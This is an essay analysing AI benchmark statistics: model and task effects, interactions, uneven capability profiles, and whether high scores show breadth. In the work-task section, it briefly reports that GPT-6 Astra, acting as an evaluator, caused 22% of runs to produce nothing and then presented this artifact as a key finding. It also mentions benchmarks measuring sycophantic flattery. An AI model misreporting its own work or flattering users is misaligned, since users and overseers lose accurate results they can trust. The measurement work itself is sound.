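Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested how ten language models treat users. One AI model played the user in conversations of up to six turns, and another judged whether the tested model showed a particular behaviour. The 26 benchmarks covered subjects such as creativity, health and emotional dependence. Positive metrics check for helpful behaviour, such as asking a student guiding questions, and negative metrics check that the model avoids harmful behaviour, such as excessive flattery. The benchmarks measure tendencies rather than abilities, but the same arithmetic applies to their scores.

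On ImpactBench's positive metrics, the models' ranking on one benchmark usually resembled their ranking on all the others combined, with a median correlation of 0.73. Epoch AI also found a median of 0.73, but it compared pairs of individual benchmarks. A benchmark normally agrees better with an average of many others than with a single other one, so the agreement between benchmarks is probably a little weaker in ImpactBench than in Epoch AI's data.

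Each model's profile is nevertheless very uneven. Averaged across models, pass rates on the benchmarks range from 34.4% to 84.0%, while the models' averages, with every benchmark counting equally, range only from 57.4% to 72.4%. The variance of the task effects is more than five times that of the model effects. A model could therefore be near the top on every benchmark and still have pass rates 50 points apart. Task effects explain most of this unevenness, and they do not affect rankings.

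GLM-5.2, an open model, came ninth of the ten overall but first on the Creativity Support Index, where it passed 87 of 96 conversations (90.6%). Adding its model effect (−5.5 points) and the benchmark's task effect (+16.8) to the grand mean of 66.3% gives an expected score of 77.6%. The other 13 points are interaction between model and task. An exception this large hardly changes the median correlation, but it would matter to a novelist choosing a model.

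The ranking on a financial advice benchmark correlated at −0.57 with the ranking on the rest. This is also interaction, but the evidence for a true reversal is weak. GPT-5.6 Terra, the OpenAI model that came first overall, passed 29 of the 54 conversations, and GLM-5.2 passed 34. With ten models, two unrelated rankings would correlate at −0.57 or lower about one time in twenty, and this was the lowest of 26 correlations. Perhaps skill at financial advice is unrelated to the overall ranking.

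Interactions can also be large when models rank in nearly the same order on different metrics. The overall rankings on positive and negative metrics correlate at 0.94. But GPT-5.6 Terra passed 75.1% of the positive tests and 68.4% of the negative ones, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, in last place, passed 59.2% and 29.8%. The weaker model has a much bigger gap between being helpful and avoiding harm. Standardising the two columns would remove most of the difference between the two models' gaps, as it did in the invented table with a perfect factor.

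Each model's stronger and weaker benchmarks were mostly the same whether the simulated user was a teenager or an adult (median correlation 0.81), so the unevenness isn't just noise. But the correlation would also be high if all models found the same benchmarks hard, so it doesn't show that each model has a distinctive profile. To test for that, an analyst would have to subtract each benchmark's average across models before computing the correlation.

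### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

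Task effects can't account for a gap between two models on the same tasks, because they cancel out:

difference in scores = difference in model effects + difference in interactions

A model effect depends on which tasks are in the table. If the table combined the work tasks with enough of the index's benchmarks to dominate the averages, the two model effects would be about equal, and nearly all of the 17-point gap would be interaction. In a table of the work tasks alone, the gap would be a difference in model effects, since Fable's average there is higher. An equal index therefore means equal ability only on the kinds of tasks the index measures.

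Equal average scores on work tasks can also hide differences between models, as an earlier pair shows. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. On the index, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead, at 166 to 164. But Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics and trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Its lead in mathematics and its deficit in software engineering largely cancel out in an average.

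Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on 206 work tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, although they call it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most and left out others, including government and real estate. So although Fable 5.2 leads on Epoch AI's work, GPT-6.2 Astra might lead at a law firm or a chip design company.

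Results in the work study also varied greatly by task. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Hong and her co-authors had stressed in October that a score of 65% is still a failure, because someone has to find and fix what is wrong. In one case, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing, and it then presented this as a key finding about the models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are equally broad when measured by passes at the employee standard, since both have none, but they might differ with a lower pass mark.

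### Failing questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

People working alone without tools correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they saw, one from each family. The best models therefore do at least as well as people on average, but they fail on different kinds of questions. In the full set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on pictures (84%) and least accurate on maths and symbol manipulation (76%). The order was reversed for models, from 98% on maths and symbols to 83% on pictures. The two groups' figures come from different sets of questions, so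 only the order is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. When listing the capitals in a sentence, three of four people left out or added a letter, a mistake that would seem absurd if a computer made it.

Task effects explain how a strong factor and an uneven profile can coexist. Nearly all the models do worse on pictures than on sums, and a weakness they share doesn't affect the correlations. The profile looks bizarre because people judge it by which tasks are easy or hard for them, and so expect anything that can solve an equation to be able to count mugs. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting.

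Unreliability on a single task is a separate problem from unevenness across tasks. A model that scores 50% on ten questions may always get the same five right, which makes it uneven, or get each question right half the time, which makes it unreliable. A user could reduce unreliability by asking several times and taking the most common answer, provided the model gives the right answer more often than any one wrong answer, but this wouldn't help with questions the model always gets wrong.

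Kelly and colleagues measured consistency as the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly on four attempts each, which requires 16 correct answers. The best five models averaged 86%. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being correct, the figure would be 61%. The actual figure is higher because a model's errors are concentrated on the same few questions.

The share of failures that are repeatable differs between models. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of solving a question at least once in four attempts and a 97.5% chance of solving it every time, so nearly all its failures are repeatable. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the figures were 83.6% and 52.6%, so four attempts would give a mixture of right and wrong answers on 31% of the questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the questions that a model didn't solve every time were ones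 it never solved, and the other half were ones it sometimes solved. A probability in a measurement model can be interpreted as describing either random responses or fixed ones, and each interpretation is partly right for these systems.

The order of a model's strengths can reverse when the tester changes a setting. With little reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon was consistent on 55.1% of the maths and symbol families and 66.8% of the picture families. With a lot of reasoning, it was consistent on 97.5% of the maths and symbol families but only 69.9% of the picture families. A claim that this model is better at maths than at seeing therefore has to specify how much reasoning it used.

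The researchers included only questions that at least one of a panel of models got wrong at least once, so these scores aren't failure rates for everyday questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were collected, which makes the comparison between them fairer, but the questions are still ones that models of that period tended to get wrong.

### Better averages, unpredictable failures

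Average scores keep rising, and users still can't tell where a model will fail. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains this by imagining tasks laid out along a line. The AI system knows the right answer at scattered points and has to estimate the answers in between. The truth wanders unpredictably from point to point, so estimates are worse in long gaps. For a task at distance a from the nearest known point on one side and b from the nearest on the other,

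expected squared error = ab / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap, where it is a quarter of the gap's length.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose planks sag more on longer spans. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But a walker spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who can't see the pylons and tolerates an average of at most 6 metres underfoot should stay off the bridge. If she could see them, she could use the short spans and avoid the long ones.

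Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the average span under the walker to 3.4 metres. The bridge is much better, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long spans and still doesn't know which spans those are. Gans argues that making AI systems larger works the same way, and that learning where a system is weak through experience is slow when tasks differ in many respects.

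His conclusion about scale depends on new pylons shortening all the spans in proportion. If the builders added two pylons to each long span and none to the short ones, the average length of the span underfoot would fall to about 2.5 metres, and the spans would be much more alike. Developers who collect complaints and train on them do something like this. Once no span is longer than 4 metres, a walker who can tolerate 6 doesn't need a map. The gap between 5 and 6.8 also depends on the tester averaging over spans. A tester who sampled tasks the way users meet them would also land on long spans 80% of the time, and would report 6.8.

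Even a user who knows a model's average accurately still doesn't know how it will do on individual tasks. Progress of this kind raises the model effect, but she needs to know the task effect and the interaction for the job in front of her. Gans's model contains only one AI system, so it can't separate the task effect from the interaction, but the difference matters in practice. If every model has the same gap, she can learn about it from published failures of other models, but checking with a second model won't reveal the mistake. If only her model has the gap, checking with another one may help.

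Humanity's First Exam contains real failures of this sort. Consistency rose from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But when one of the 12 most consistent models made any mistake in a family, 61% to 85% of the time it made mistakes on only one of the four variants and got the other three right on all six attempts. A user who had watched the model solve those three would reasonably have trusted it with the fourth.

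Failures may also become harder to notice as models improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader could catch only by comparing several sources.

### Why do models share weaknesses?

Calling a shared weakness a task effect names it without explaining it. Shared weaknesses are often very specific. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 questions on each of three runs, including 62% of the questions about counting. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive reasoning about pictures, shows a similar pattern. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. In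 one of Kelly and colleagues' four-variant families, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant. That variant drew 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three together drew 11 in 324.

Some apparent weaknesses may result from how a benchmark is scored. In ImpactBench, none of the ten models passed any of the 420 conversations that tested whether they would avoid intruding on a user's planning. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the criteria and the judge before attributing these failures to the models.

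The visual errors are harder to dismiss, since people answer most of the questions correctly. Developers may train on similar pictures with similar captions, which rarely include details such as the exact number of keys on a ring. Their models may also convert images into numbers in similar ways and lose the same details. Longer reasoning helps much more with text than with pictures, which suggests that the visual information is often missing or wrong before the reasoning starts. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used tasks that require a viewer to keep looking back at different parts of an image. People averaged 96.1%, and the best of six models from mid-2026 scored 10.6%. Those models are out of date, but the result fits the idea that models lose too much information when they process an image only once.

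None of these studies tests the explanations against each other. That would take training experiments, such as training two copies of a model on the same pictures but having them encode the pictures differently. The weakness doesn't seem inevitable, since GPT-6.2 Astra was consistent on 90.2% of the picture families in Humanity's First Exam, compared with 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2.

### Does a high score on a varied battery show breadth?

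A defender of the general factor could accept all of this and still object that it understates the evidence. Suppose a set of tests covers law, programming, pictures and office work, and one model has the highest factor score. The first component is usually close to a plain average of the test scores, so the model can't have got that score by doing well on only one test. The defender would say that the model must therefore be broader than a chess engine.

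This is a good argument when the scores are high. If a model averages 95% on 20 tests with a pass mark of 60%, it has lost 100 points in total. It loses more than 40 points on each test it fails, so it can have failed two at most. A model that averages 65% has lost 700 points and could have failed as many as 17. Each model might rank first in its own group, with the same factor score.

A model can rank first on a varied set of tasks and still fail most of them. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on paid freelance projects in architecture, video, audio, data analysis and other fields, and counts a project as done only if the result is at least as good as a professional's. In July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 15.8%. The same model came first on the knowledge-work benchmark that The Decoder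 described, while fully solving 3% of the tasks. Newer models do better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out the Remote Labor Index as a large gain for Fable 5.2. This gain is evidence of greater breadth because the share of acceptable projects went up. Rank alone would not show that, since the model could have had the same rank because other models got worse.

The argument also needs the battery to represent the tasks that someone cares about. If the 20 tests were a random sample of those tasks and a model passed them all, we could be 95% confident that it would pass at least 86% of the rest. But testers don't choose tasks at random. They prefer tasks that are easy to describe and mark, which are also the ones models do best. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three wide-ranging sets of work tasks, including the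 freelance index. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole jobs.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam come close to meeting both conditions for a modest claim. It was consistent on 98.3% of the families in maths and symbols, 88.9% in reasoning and language, 90.1% in spatial problems and 90.2% in pictures. The researchers picked the questions because models got them wrong. The results are good evidence of breadth across short, simple questions, and that evidence doesn't depend on other models having taken the test.
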